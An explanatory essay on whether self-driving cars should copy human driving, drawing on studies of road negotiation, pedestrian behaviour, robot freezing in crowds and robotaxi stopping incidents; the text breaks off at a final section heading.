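# Why self-driving cars should drive like human drivers: predictability, unwritten road norms and acceptance by other road users

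## What it means for a self-driving car to drive like a human

A self-driving car has an automated system that does all the driving, without human supervision, in the places and conditions it is approved for. One that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now gives more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides a week in 15 cities, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Tesla runs cars without a supervisor in Texas and Florida. Motional, a Hyundai company, has begun serving Uber customers in Las Vegas with driverless cars, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was present in 30 cities by October 2026 and takes orders for fully driverless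 rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers learned what to expect of a car by watching people drive. Researchers and engineers therefore commonly claim that a self-driving car should move, give way and show courtesy as a person would, because other road users will then know what it is about to do. It is harder to say which parts of human driving the car should copy, and which drivers it should copy.

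### Two cars and an obstruction

Suppose a van is parked in one lane of a street. Driver A has to move into the oncoming lane to get round it, and driver C is coming the other way. In *Negotiating the traffic*, Chater, Misyak and colleagues (2019) analyse a case of this kind as a game of "chicken". One of the two drivers has to give way. If neither does, they collide, and if both do, they both wait.

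C is staying in lane, so C would naturally have priority. But if C is moving very slowly, A has time to get past unless C speeds up. A therefore has to guess whether C will accelerate, while C guesses whether A will pull out. A's forecast depends on what A thinks C expects A to do, which depends on what C thinks A expects, and so on with no natural stopping point. For this reason Chater and colleagues doubt that drivers treat one another simply as moving objects whose paths they have to extrapolate. They propose that each driver imagines what the two of them would agree on if they could stop and talk, and then acts on that agreement. They call this "virtual bargaining" and allow that other theories may also explain the behaviour. On any of these theories the two drivers must reach compatible answers, so a self-driving car in A's place could compute a sensible plan and still cause a crash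 if C had a different plan in mind.

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes implicit from explicit communication between road users. Implicit communication is behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or a request. For example, easing off the accelerator early slows a driver's car and can show another driver that the first means to yield. Explicit communication does not affect the road user's own movement or perception and serves only to signal, as when a driver waves another through. Horns, indicators and the lights or text displays that some developers fit to the outside of self-driving cars are also explicit communication.

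On this definition, implicit communication need not be deliberate. To a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, a driver braking for a pothole may look exactly like one who is yielding. Any change in a self-driving car's speed therefore communicates something, whether or not an engineer intended it to. People can see where a human driver is looking, but as Markkula and colleagues point out, a self-driving car's sensors do not usually turn towards what they are detecting. Unless the car has an external display, it has to communicate almost entirely through its motion.

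Explicit signals can also be ambiguous. If C flashes the headlights, C may be inviting A to go or warning A to keep out of the way, and A has to judge which from C's change of speed and local habit. An article from Warwick Business School, *autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads*, adds that a flash can be a greeting to a friend, a hint that something is wrong with the other car, or a complaint about the other person's driving. A programmer could write a rule for each context, but the number of contexts seems unlimited.

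### Motion, norms and competence

People who ask for "human-like" driving may be asking for any of three things.

Human-like motion is the easiest aspect to define, because engineers can measure speed, braking and the gaps a driver keeps or accepts. Mcity, a research partnership at the University of Michigan, worked with Toyota to study whether drivers waiting to join or cross a stream of traffic take the next gap. Mcity's *Designing AVs to be safe, courteous starts with understanding how people think* (2022) describes more than 5,000 accepted or rejected gaps at a junction in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where drivers turned left across oncoming traffic, and more than 22,000 data points from roundabouts, in dry weather, rain and snow. Drivers at the roundabouts decided mainly by how soon the next car would arrive, while those at the junction decided mainly by how far away it was. The researchers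 attribute this difference to people judging speed well when a car crosses their field of view and badly when it comes straight at them.

Mcity suggests that with enough such data, a self-driving car could drive in a way statistically indistinguishable from human drivers in the same situation. That may not be a good idea at the Jackson Hole junction, because a driver who judges a gap by distance leaves the least time when the oncoming car is fastest. A self-driving car can measure that car's speed, and if it copied the human gap, it would copy a weakness of human eyesight.

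Human-like norms concern who goes first and what drivers tolerate from one another. An unwritten norm is a shared expectation about road behaviour that is not in the traffic code, or that departs from it. Some cover matters the law leaves open, such as the local meaning of a headlight flash. Others allow small breaches of the law, as when a whole line of traffic runs slightly above the speed limit and nobody minds. These norms also include courtesy, which means voluntarily giving up time or priority for another road user's benefit, as when a driver on a main road pauses to let someone out of a side street. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a research review, holds that social norms like these usually dominate when drivers negotiate with each other. A car can move as smoothly as a skilled human driver and still violate these norms, for example by pulling away from a junction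 out of turn.

Driving like a human also involves competence, which is how well the driver sees, judges and reacts. Competent drivers slow down when a ball rolls into the road because a child may follow it. But human drivers also get tired, look at their phones, drink and misjudge speeds. Nobody wants a self-driving car to copy these failings, so a standard of "as good as a human driver" needs to specify which human driver. The average driver's record includes driving while tired, distracted or drunk. British law sets a higher benchmark for self-driving cars, that of a careful and competent driver. The Mcity project shows how easily the two standards are confused. Its method would match a car to the full range of drivers at a junction, good and bad, while John Lenneman of Toyota, who worked on the project, hopes for the courtesy "you expect from the best human drivers". A dataset of ordinary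 traffic supplies only the first of these targets.

### The argument for driving like a person

With the senses separated, the case for human-like driving comes to this:

1. People predict what a car will do from their experience of human drivers.
2. Wrong predictions cause delay and collisions.
3. Unwritten norms settle what the written rules leave open.
4. People accept cars that they can predict.

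A self-driving car should drive as people do. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same argument in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*. They write that other road users have come to expect small gestures of courtesy and slight changes of speed that show a willingness to cooperate, and that a car that reproduces these will be easier to understand and therefore safer and more acceptable. They offer this as a reason for building their system and do not test it. Their main results come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and cover following distance, speed and smoothness, but not whether anyone trusted the car.

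Some of these premises are better supported than others. It is plausible that people carry their expectations over from human drivers to automated cars, and research reviewed by Markkula and colleagues supports this, since pedestrians seem to read the intentions of automated vehicles in much the same way as those of ordinary cars. The premise that wrong predictions cause harm has the strongest support. The same review cites work on fatal junction crashes, which found that a key contributing factor was one driver's assumption that another would yield, and a study of near misses between cars and pedestrians that found similar misunderstandings. Both findings concern human drivers. Automated cars also raise the worry of excessive caution, which may cause congestion and frustration. Mcity gives the example of a car that endangers the traffic around it by repeatedly braking hard when nothing is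 in the way.

The written rules clearly leave gaps, as the case of A and C shows, but what follows from this is less clear. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* warns that cars which keep strictly to the law may confuse drivers who follow social norms, and that a car wavering between yielding and passing could cause accidents or jams. But the wavering car may be obeying every norm, written and unwritten. Its fault is indecision, which could be fixed without making it drive any more like a human.

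Acceptance is the weakest part of the case for human-like driving. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) lists what researchers have meant by the term: trust, perceived risk, usefulness, ease of use, adherence to social norms, and the legibility of the car's behaviour, among others. Predictability affects some of these but has little to do with the rest. A commuter may resent a robotaxi precisely because they know how it will behave at a certain junction. The same paper criticises researchers who design software for interacting with other drivers because they tend to leave actual interactions out of their evaluations, so the claim is made more confidently than the direct evidence supports.

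Even if all four premises are true, they support only part of the conclusion. They are reasons for a self-driving car to move like a human driver and follow human-like norms, but not to have human-like competence, except perhaps where other people have learned to allow for a particular human failing.

### Measuring surprise

"Wrong prediction" can be given a number. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, a paper by Waymo researchers, take over a measure from information theory. The surprise of an action x is minus the logarithm of the probability P(x) that the observer gave it beforehand:

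surprise(x) = −log P(x)

When the logarithm is to base 2, surprise is measured in bits. Suppose a car is approaching a clear green light and the drivers behind expect it to go through with probability 0.98. If it goes, the surprise is −log₂ 0.98, or 0.03 bits. If it stops, the surprise is −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits, which is between the surprise of getting five heads in a row with a fair coin and that of getting six.

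The probability depends on the observer. Suppose the car stopped because a child had run out in front of it. A pedestrian who saw the child would find the stop unsurprising, while the driver behind, who saw only a green light, would still get the full 5.6 bits. High surprise means that someone else on the road had the wrong plan, which is dangerous even when the car was right. Traffic researchers had linked surprise to danger long before they had the formula. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues quote a 1980 definition that includes an "atypical or unusual action" by one road user as part of a traffic conflict.

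On a real road, a probability such as 0.98 has to be estimated, and Dinparastdjadid and colleagues did this with a model trained on observed traffic. At each moment the model predicts several paths that a car might take, with a weight for each and a spread of possible positions along it. The researchers then compare where the car actually went with what the model predicted a second or two earlier. The classic formula was made for separate outcomes like "go" and "stop", but position varies continuously, so they also devised new measures. One of these, Antithesis, measures how far an outcome that had seemed unlikely has become likely. They tried the measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, in which one car cut in on its neighbour and another braked abruptly in the middle of a right turn. Antithesis peaked in both, but the peaks were lower when the earlier prediction was more recent,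 so the result depends partly on how far back the analyst chooses to look. Two events are only a demonstration. A network trained on Waymo's recordings may also make different predictions from the people it stands for, such as a cyclist at the kerb.

### Objections

More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, the great majority in traffic that people drive, so self-driving cars should not copy human driving skill wholesale. Defenders of human-like driving can reply, with some fairness, that they want cars to follow human road manners without repeating human mistakes. Judging how far robotaxi fleets have avoided those mistakes requires their crash records. But the left turns at Jackson Hole suggest that manners and mistakes are not always separable, because the gap that other drivers expect a car to take may itself result from an error.

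Human norms also include breaking the law. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always obey traffic rules, and call running a red light "pretty normal but dangerous". If self-driving cars should follow unwritten norms because drivers follow them, the same reasoning supports copying some illegal habits. A company that does so decides in advance to break the law in every car it runs, which no single speeding driver does. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing which habits to copy. Their system evaluates its driving by how often it intrudes on space that another road user has a right to, and it puts safety first. That is a reasonable way to choose among human habits, but it means a habit no longer deserves copying just because humans have it.

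The objection that goes deepest leaves human failings aside. People can learn. If self-driving cars had a consistent style of their own, road users might come to predict it as well as they predict each other, and then predictable would no longer mean human-like. The surprise measure makes the point sharply. Imagine, absurdly, a fleet that stops at 98 of every 100 clear green lights. At first each stop costs the drivers behind 5.6 bits. Once they have learned the habit it costs them 0.03, and their average surprise, counting the rare occasions when the car drives on, is about 0.14 bits per light, the same as for a human driver who goes 98 times in 100. A car that stopped at half of all green lights, at random, would cost them a full bit every time, however long they studied it. In the long run consistency is what keeps surprise down. (The fleet would still infuriate everyone behind it. Being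 easy to predict does not make a behaviour a good one.)

Some definitions of predictability rule out the possibility that people could get used to an unfamiliar driving style. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes changes to a safety standard for vehicle electronics, describes predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a vehicle's motion, but proposes to measure it by the distance between the vehicle's path and the paths in large records of human driving. An unfamiliar style would always score badly on this measure, even after observers had got used to it. It would be fairer to ask people what the car will do next and count their errors, and the paper mentions forecast errors of that sort as another established method.

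It is unclear whether people would learn a machine's driving style. They would have to recognise the car as self-driving, meet such cars often, and find that different companies' cars behave much alike, and today's traffic meets these conditions only in part. Chater and colleagues describe a case that meets them, in which highly distinctive "pods" have simple, reactive behaviour and no manual controls, and people adjust to them as they do to other machines. They consider the scientific problem there routine, whereas unmarked self-driving cars in mixed traffic would need human-level skill at negotiating and would have to pass something like a Turing test for driving. They worry that people might still treat the pods as human drivers and try to negotiate with them, and suggest seating the passengers facing backwards as one remedy.

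## Cars that stop without a clear reason: video studies of junctions and kerbs

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen collected 70 YouTube videos, 18 hours in all, that enthusiasts had filmed during rides in self-driving cars. The paper won a best paper award at CHI, a leading research conference on human–computer interaction. The footage shows Waymo's cars and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. The researchers went through selected sequences movement by movement, because what a movement means in traffic depends largely on its timing. A car that moves off just before its neighbour claims its turn, for example, but if it waits a second longer it may be cutting in.

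The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, waiting to cross at a place with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family begins to walk across, the car starts moving again, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back opens the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

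The adults seem to have read the car's slowing as an offer to let them cross, and they waved to decline it. The car stopped anyway, which in effect repeated the offer. Eleven seconds on a quiet street is long enough for most people to conclude that the car will wait, and it pulled away just as the adults acted on that conclusion.

The clip does not show why the car behaved like this. The software may have missed the wave, or detected it but not used it, or the planner may have treated people who had stood still for 11 seconds as not going to cross. Even someone sitting in the car can get the reason wrong. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a test car that kept stopping shortly before a pick-up zone for pedestrians. The experienced safety driver had assumed a different cause, but a display of the concepts active in the car's neural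 network pointed to the parked vehicles nearby. When the driver restarted the car further from them, it drove on.

*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes the halting problem, in which a self-driving car stops for no visible reason and other road users cannot tell whether it is yielding to them or stuck. The name is a pun on a theorem about computer programs. The triggers can be trivial. Brown's January 2024 essay, *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, mentions a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop and a traffic cone slightly out of place. People resolve such situations with a gesture, the horn or a glance.

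### What enthusiasts' clips can establish

Clips like these prove that a problem exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. The person filming chooses which rides to post. A fan may leave out the embarrassing ones, and someone who wants viewers may post little else. Researchers then select the most revealing moments from those clips. Brown's claim that halting was the cars' most common behaviour in unusual situations therefore holds for the recordings but can't safely be extended beyond them. Complaints from the public have the same weakness. A commenter quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) describes robotaxis stopping at random "multiple times a day", but people who have seen nothing odd seldom write in.

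According to the magazine Vice, an earlier study by Brown drew on 93 online videos, mostly of Tesla's Autopilot, because the companies released so little data. Measuring how often cars make false starts would require a record of every encounter, including the uneventful ones. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) offers a start with rules that search Waymo's published driving data for four-way stops, identified by four stop signs forming a convex quadrilateral, and pick out the self-driving cars that pass through. With enough of these encounters, someone could count false starts per thousand, although Waymo would still have chosen which recordings to publish.

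The airport study in *Walking with Robots* removes one of the two layers of selection, since the researchers did the filming themselves. They followed two floor-cleaning robots through a large European airport and recorded six hours of video. In one sequence, a couple and a mother with a child are walking across a hall towards a robot. If it kept going, it would probably be out of their way in time, but it stops directly in their path. Both groups stop too. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, one group on each side, and the robot sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, who have to hurry to get past. The order of events is the same as at the kerb. Brown and colleagues still picked the 40 most noteworthy moments from their video, and they say they did not aim to do a quantitative evaluation.

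### Offers made with gaps, speed and position

Human drivers also stop and start around one another, mostly without confusion. Brown, Eric Laurier and Vinkhuyzen studied how they do this in *Designing motion* (2023), using video of ordinary traffic in five countries. They identified five elements of motion: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these elements to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency and preferences.

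Suppose driver B wants to move into driver A's lane. B indicates and drifts towards the lane marking, which together amount to a request. If A eases off, B can read the drop in speed and the widening gap in front of A's car as an offer. B accepts by steering in promptly at about A's speed. B can also refuse by cancelling the indicator and returning to the middle of the old lane, and A then speeds up and closes the gap. Or A may not make the offer, and instead hold speed or move up behind the car in front.

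None of these elements means much alone. A's slowing looks like a reply only because the gap opens just after B's request. B also has to take up the offer quickly, because if B does nothing for three seconds, A will probably decide that B isn't coming and close the gap, perhaps just as B starts to move.

The self-driving car at the kerb gave the family conflicting signals about whether it would wait. Its slowing and stopping suggested that it would, but it stopped right beside them, which left that in doubt, and then it started moving again. A human driver who accepted the family's wave would have picked up speed at once, while still some way off. One who insisted on waiting would probably have stopped short, leaving a clear gap in front of the bonnet, and stayed put.

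Obvious cooperation between road users may be fairly rare. *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) cites a study of German roads that found about one cooperative action per road user per hour. That figure presumably leaves out the small adjustments that drivers make without noticing. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours a week would still encounter about 100,000 such occasions.

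### Starting together at a four-way stop

Many American junctions have a stop sign on every approach. The driver who arrives first goes first, and drivers who arrive almost together have to work out who goes. The ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* reports that one of Google's test cars got stuck at such a junction in 2009 because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they did not. Google later worked on making its cars inch forward and look for an opening. According to Fortune (2015), creeping forward at the stop sign helps because it shows other drivers which way a car is about to go.

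Self-driving cars cause trouble when they treat every small movement as creeping forward. In 2015 the cycling site road.cc published an account by a cyclist who met a Google car at a four-way stop. The car had priority because it had reached its line a fraction of a second earlier, so the cyclist waited, balancing on the pedals. After several seconds the car began to go. The bicycle then rolled forward an inch and the car stopped at once, although a human driver would have seen that the cyclist was only keeping balance.

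The same stand-off can arise between two cars. Suppose each car waits until the other has been still for two seconds, then moves off, but brakes if it detects the other moving. If they stop at the same time, they will start together, brake together and begin counting again. This repeats until one starts early enough for the other to detect it in time, or one keeps going. Computers that share a network cable solve a similar problem by waiting for a random interval before they send again, and this would also work for two robotaxis. It would work less well with a human driver, who may take a long random pause as an invitation to go first.

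Human drivers still meet this problem. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, published in early 2026, Brown describes self-driving cars that halt at a four-way stop and take a very long time to go. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car, so they stop again, and the other driver has no idea whether they are going. Hesitation is no longer the only complaint. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo that left a four-way stop alongside the neighbouring car instead of waiting its turn.

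The worst case is a deadlock, in which self-driving cars wait for one another to move. *STCLocker* (2025), a paper on software testing, represents each car as a point, with an arrow to any car it is waiting for, and defines a deadlock as a closed loop of arrows. *CoSafe* (2026) gives the smallest example, in which two self-driving cars stall at a junction without signals because their predicted paths overlap and each waits for the other.

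Such a loop can form even when everybody obeys the law. *eHMI for All* (2026) uses one in a virtual-reality experiment. A driver wants to turn left at a German crossroads without signs or lights, with one car coming from the right and a self-driving car opposite. German law gives priority to the vehicle from the right and requires a driver turning left to yield to oncoming traffic. In that layout every vehicle has to wait for another, so somebody must give up priority or take it out of turn. A car that applied the written rules perfectly could wait indefinitely. But a self-driving car need not behave much like a human driver to resolve this. If it always gave way in this situation, and showed it by staying back from the line until the others had gone, it would soon become easy to predict.

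### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also halt when nobody is contesting its path, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's path-planning software calculates that "all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains the cause.

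A conventional planner forecasts where each person nearby will go, then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The forecasts become less precise with time. If the estimate of a pedestrian's speed is off by up to half a metre per second, the predicted position can be off by up to one metre after two seconds and two metres after four. With ten people in a room, the areas where they might be soon cover the floor.

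Trautman argues that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not solve the problem, though many researchers have tried to improve forecasting. If two people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, the space between them is too narrow, so the robot has to go round them both even when its planner knows their paths exactly. In a dense crowd there is no way round. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way. People cross such rooms constantly because others turn a shoulder or step aside for them, and the forecasts are exact only if nobody does this for the robot.

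Trautman's remedy is to forecast everybody together, with the robot as one of the crowd:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

Each p on the right is the probability of a path if the others were not there. The factor ψ lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two bodies close together. It is a product, over every pair and every moment, of terms of the form

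1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. With α = 1, a term is zero when the two are in the same place and approaches one as they move apart. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the robot one step along its own, observes the crowd and calculates again.

An example with invented numbers shows why the robot no longer freezes. A 30-centimetre sidestep is one standard deviation from the path each of the two walkers would prefer, and a detour round both of them is three standard deviations from the robot's preferred path. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, two sidesteps reduce their product to e^(−½) × e^(−½), or 37% of its maximum, while the detour reduces it to e^(−4.5), about 1%. As long as both plans keep everyone equally far apart, the robot goes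 straight ahead and the walkers move slightly apart. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles in effect sets their standard deviations to zero, which excludes the plan in which they move over.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea with a robot that had to cross six metres of a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during lunch. Diners hardly noticed the robot at first, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs, with the robot controlled by one of several planners or by a person with a remote control. The planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as the human operator.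 A simpler planner that only reacted to people nearby failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot in every run and probably influenced the crowd, but this applied to all the planners, so the comparison between them is still fairly good evidence.

It is weaker evidence about cars, because an oncoming driver who fails to make room gets hit, while a diner who fails to step aside is only bumped by a slow robot. The cooperative planner is only as safe as its estimate of how much people will accommodate it, and that estimate can be too high or too low. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) illustrates this with a robot and a pedestrian approaching a doorway from opposite sides, with room for both to pass. A planner that expects no accommodation moves the robot out of the way unnecessarily. One that plans jointly, but assumes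 the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in open space, predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dart through, and plans an equally pushy move for the robot. Both pass through comfortably only when the planner lets each party's flexibility change as they get closer. The doorway is a worked example, not an experiment, but Sun and colleagues make a plausible case that a self-driving car creeping timidly across a junction has a mild form of the same problem.

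*Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* observes that earlier planning methods for cars treated other road users much like parked cars. This approach can make a car freeze. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a car that plans by predicting how a human driver will respond to each of its moves. In a driving simulator, this earned the automated car a significantly higher score than treating people as obstacles did. But the score measured how well the car achieved its own aims, so it doesn't show that the people around it were safer or trusted it more. A video from the back seat can't show whether a robotaxi stopped because of an older kind of planner, a faulty sensor or some other problem.

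### When stopping is the safe choice

Engineers have good reasons for making a car stop when its software cannot cope. The car should slow, pull over if it can, stop and switch on its hazard lights, reaching a state they call the minimal risk condition. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, accept that this makes sense for mechanical faults and for sensors degraded by bad weather. A car that cannot sense the road or steer is dangerous mainly because it is moving, so stopping removes most of the danger.

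The logic also assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, which is easier on a wide, quiet street than on a narrow or busy one. In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked the travel lanes. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over, as they should have, but partly obstructed traffic, including at a ramp. During a power cut, human drivers had to swerve round cars that had stopped abruptly. A car that stops unexpectedly may also be hit from behind. In 12 of the 16 minor accidents that Fortune reported, human drivers ran into the back of Google's cars, possibly because the cars drove too cautiously. Tandon and colleagues gathered their incidents from news reports, hearings and official documents, so, like the YouTube clips, these incidents show what kinds of failure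 occur but not how common they are.

In one case on their list, though, it would have been far better for the car to stay stopped, even in a live lane. In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, became involved in a crash in San Francisco after a human driver hit a pedestrian. By the company's account, which Brown quotes, the robotaxi detected a collision and stopped, then tried to pull over out of the traffic and dragged the person about 20 feet. It had moved again before anyone established where the person was.

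Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding them over long periods, argues in the article from Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A bus that halts abruptly in front of people in a hurry confuses them, and she wants it to notice when others are making room and accelerate quickly into the space. A considerate driver does the same, but if a car misreads the situation, accelerating can injure people, whereas waiting usually delays them by a few seconds.

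A less ambitious remedy would have been for the car to stay still until the family at the kerb had either crossed or stepped well back. The car would have needed to track four people, but not to understand a wave. Nobody would have had to jump, though the family might have kept waving for a while and the drivers behind might have lost patience.

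## How pedestrians respond to a car with no visible driver

The family at the kerb waved the driverless car on, but there was nobody inside to see them. If pedestrians and drivers usually settle who goes first by waving and making eye contact, removing the driver takes away their main way of doing so. But pedestrians may mostly watch the car, in which case how and when it slows down matters much more than the empty driver's seat.

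### Looks, waves and braking in ordinary traffic

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters at six crossing places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. In each encounter, a pedestrian and a driver reached the same piece of road at about the same time, and one observer followed the pedestrian while another followed the driver. Nobody sounded a horn, and fewer than 1% of drivers flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, but 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

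Drivers gave way mainly by slowing down. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 73% slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the Leeds junction, where drivers had priority, 30% slowed and 7% stopped. At an unmarked spot in Munich where people cross anyway, none of the 25 drivers slowed.

Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing To Cross*, also found that nearly everybody looks and few people gesture. In 346 short clips from about 240 hours of driving, mostly in the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk and in Toronto, they counted 365 first looks and glances, 13 hand gestures and 11 nods. They report non-verbal communication in more than 90% of crossings because they count looking at the oncoming car as communication, so the two studies differ only in what they call a look. Under the definition that Markkula and colleagues use, a look that a pedestrian needs in order to see the car is implicit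 communication.

Neither study shows how often pedestrians and drivers actually make eye contact. Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their checklist after a trial run because observers on the pavement could not tell whether it had happened. When they questioned pedestrians who had just crossed, 27% said they had used eye contact to show the driver that they meant to go, while about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. People remember more eye contact when they talk about their crossings in general. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of American cities with driverless cars for *It's just another car driving*, and 31 described making eye contact with human drivers. The interviewers had asked about eye contact directly, and people probably remember an awkward crossing longer than an easy one.

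The observations in the three European cities come mainly from roads with a 50 km/h limit, outside rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more gestures where traffic is slow or where two road users are stuck waiting for each other. The family at the kerb was stuck in this way, so the fact that waves are generally rare doesn't prove that a car can safely ignore one.

When a driver gives way, pedestrians see the car slow gently over several seconds. Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection*, used overhead recordings of a junction with a zebra crossing in Aachen. The 63 drivers who gave way to a pedestrian began slowing about 43 metres before the crossing, at an average of 29 km/h, and took just over seven seconds to slow to about 5 km/h. Their braking averaged 0.88 metres per second squared. The 211 drivers who met no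 pedestrians also slowed for the junction, starting about 40 metres away, but only to 19 km/h. Because both groups began slowing at about the same distance, a pedestrian at this junction learns very little from when a car starts to brake and has to watch how far its speed falls.

### A driver dressed as a seat

In 2015 Californian rules still required a person behind the wheel of every self-driving test car, so for *Ghost Driver* Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid the driver in a costume shaped like a car seat. They made it from wire mesh and papier-mâché and put an ordinary seat cover over it. The driver looked out through thin black fabric in the headrest, wore black gloves and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car was an electric Volkswagen Golf with dummy sensors on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

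The team ran the study at two sites on the Stanford campus, a car park exit that crosses a pavement where pedestrians have priority, and a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Cameras recorded 49 people at the car park and 18 at the circle. A coordinator radioed the driver when somebody was coming, so that the car and pedestrian would arrive together. On the first day, the driver approached conservatively. On the second day, the driver approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly moved forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross.

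Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed there was no driver and 26 believed the car was driving itself. Most people nevertheless crossed in front of it as they would have with any car. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided its path by walking round it. Both did so on the second day, when the car was restarting after its stops, and both looked for a driver first. Others slowed or stopped when the car restarted. One described waiting to see what it would do, starting to cross, and stopping again because "it intended to start".

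When researchers staged the kind of false start that made the family jump back onto the pavement, it had a similar but milder effect. The empty seat alone had little effect. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people have had plenty of practice at crossing without seeing the driver, for example at night. They also point out that eye contact puts pressure on drivers, citing an experiment in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Staring can't put that pressure on a car's software, so they conclude that pedestrians "do not need to give robots 'the look.'"

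The experiment had no comparison group that met the same car with a visible driver, so it can show that people manage without a driver's signals, but not that they manage equally well. The setting was a campus in Silicon Valley, and the people who stopped to talk may have been the ones who liked the car. People were probably also more patient with the car because it was new to them. The only person who seemed upset by its creeping said that a human driver would have got a much worse reaction. People may become less tolerant as they get used to such cars.

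In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on the University of Nottingham campus with a Nissan Leaf. They analysed the behaviour of 520 pedestrians on video and received 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 said they trusted the car to stop, and 37 crossed in front of it. The other six crossed behind it or changed their route. Respondents most often named the car's speed (25 people) and its distance (18) as what had mattered most in their decision, while ten named the external display that the car carried for most of the study. Only 33 of the 64 were sure that the car was driving itself, and another 20 did not know. The car gave way to everyone, which justified pedestrians' trust but meant that the study did not test how they would react if it failed to yield.

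When asked what a future self-driving car should communicate, most of the same respondents wanted explicit signals such as gestures, lights and sounds. People evidently want more signals than they use. In *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), an earlier hidden-driver study from Nottingham, some pedestrians also gestured to the car themselves, apparently to show that they meant to cross or to thank it. Much of this may be habit, and a thank-you wave that nobody sees does no harm. A missed wave meaning "you go first" matters more, because the person who makes it will expect the car to go.

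Studies have found both more and less caution among pedestrians facing self-driving cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarises a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles in which 60 people hesitated in front of self-driving cars, starting later and taking longer to cross. It also lists an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in risky situations in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers. The results may differ because the first study recorded people's movements and the second recorded what they thought they would do. In the Versailles experiment, people also tended to cross at shorter gaps when a self-driving car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane, so a self-driving car that gives way may put pedestrians at risk from human drivers.

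### Three seconds at the kerb

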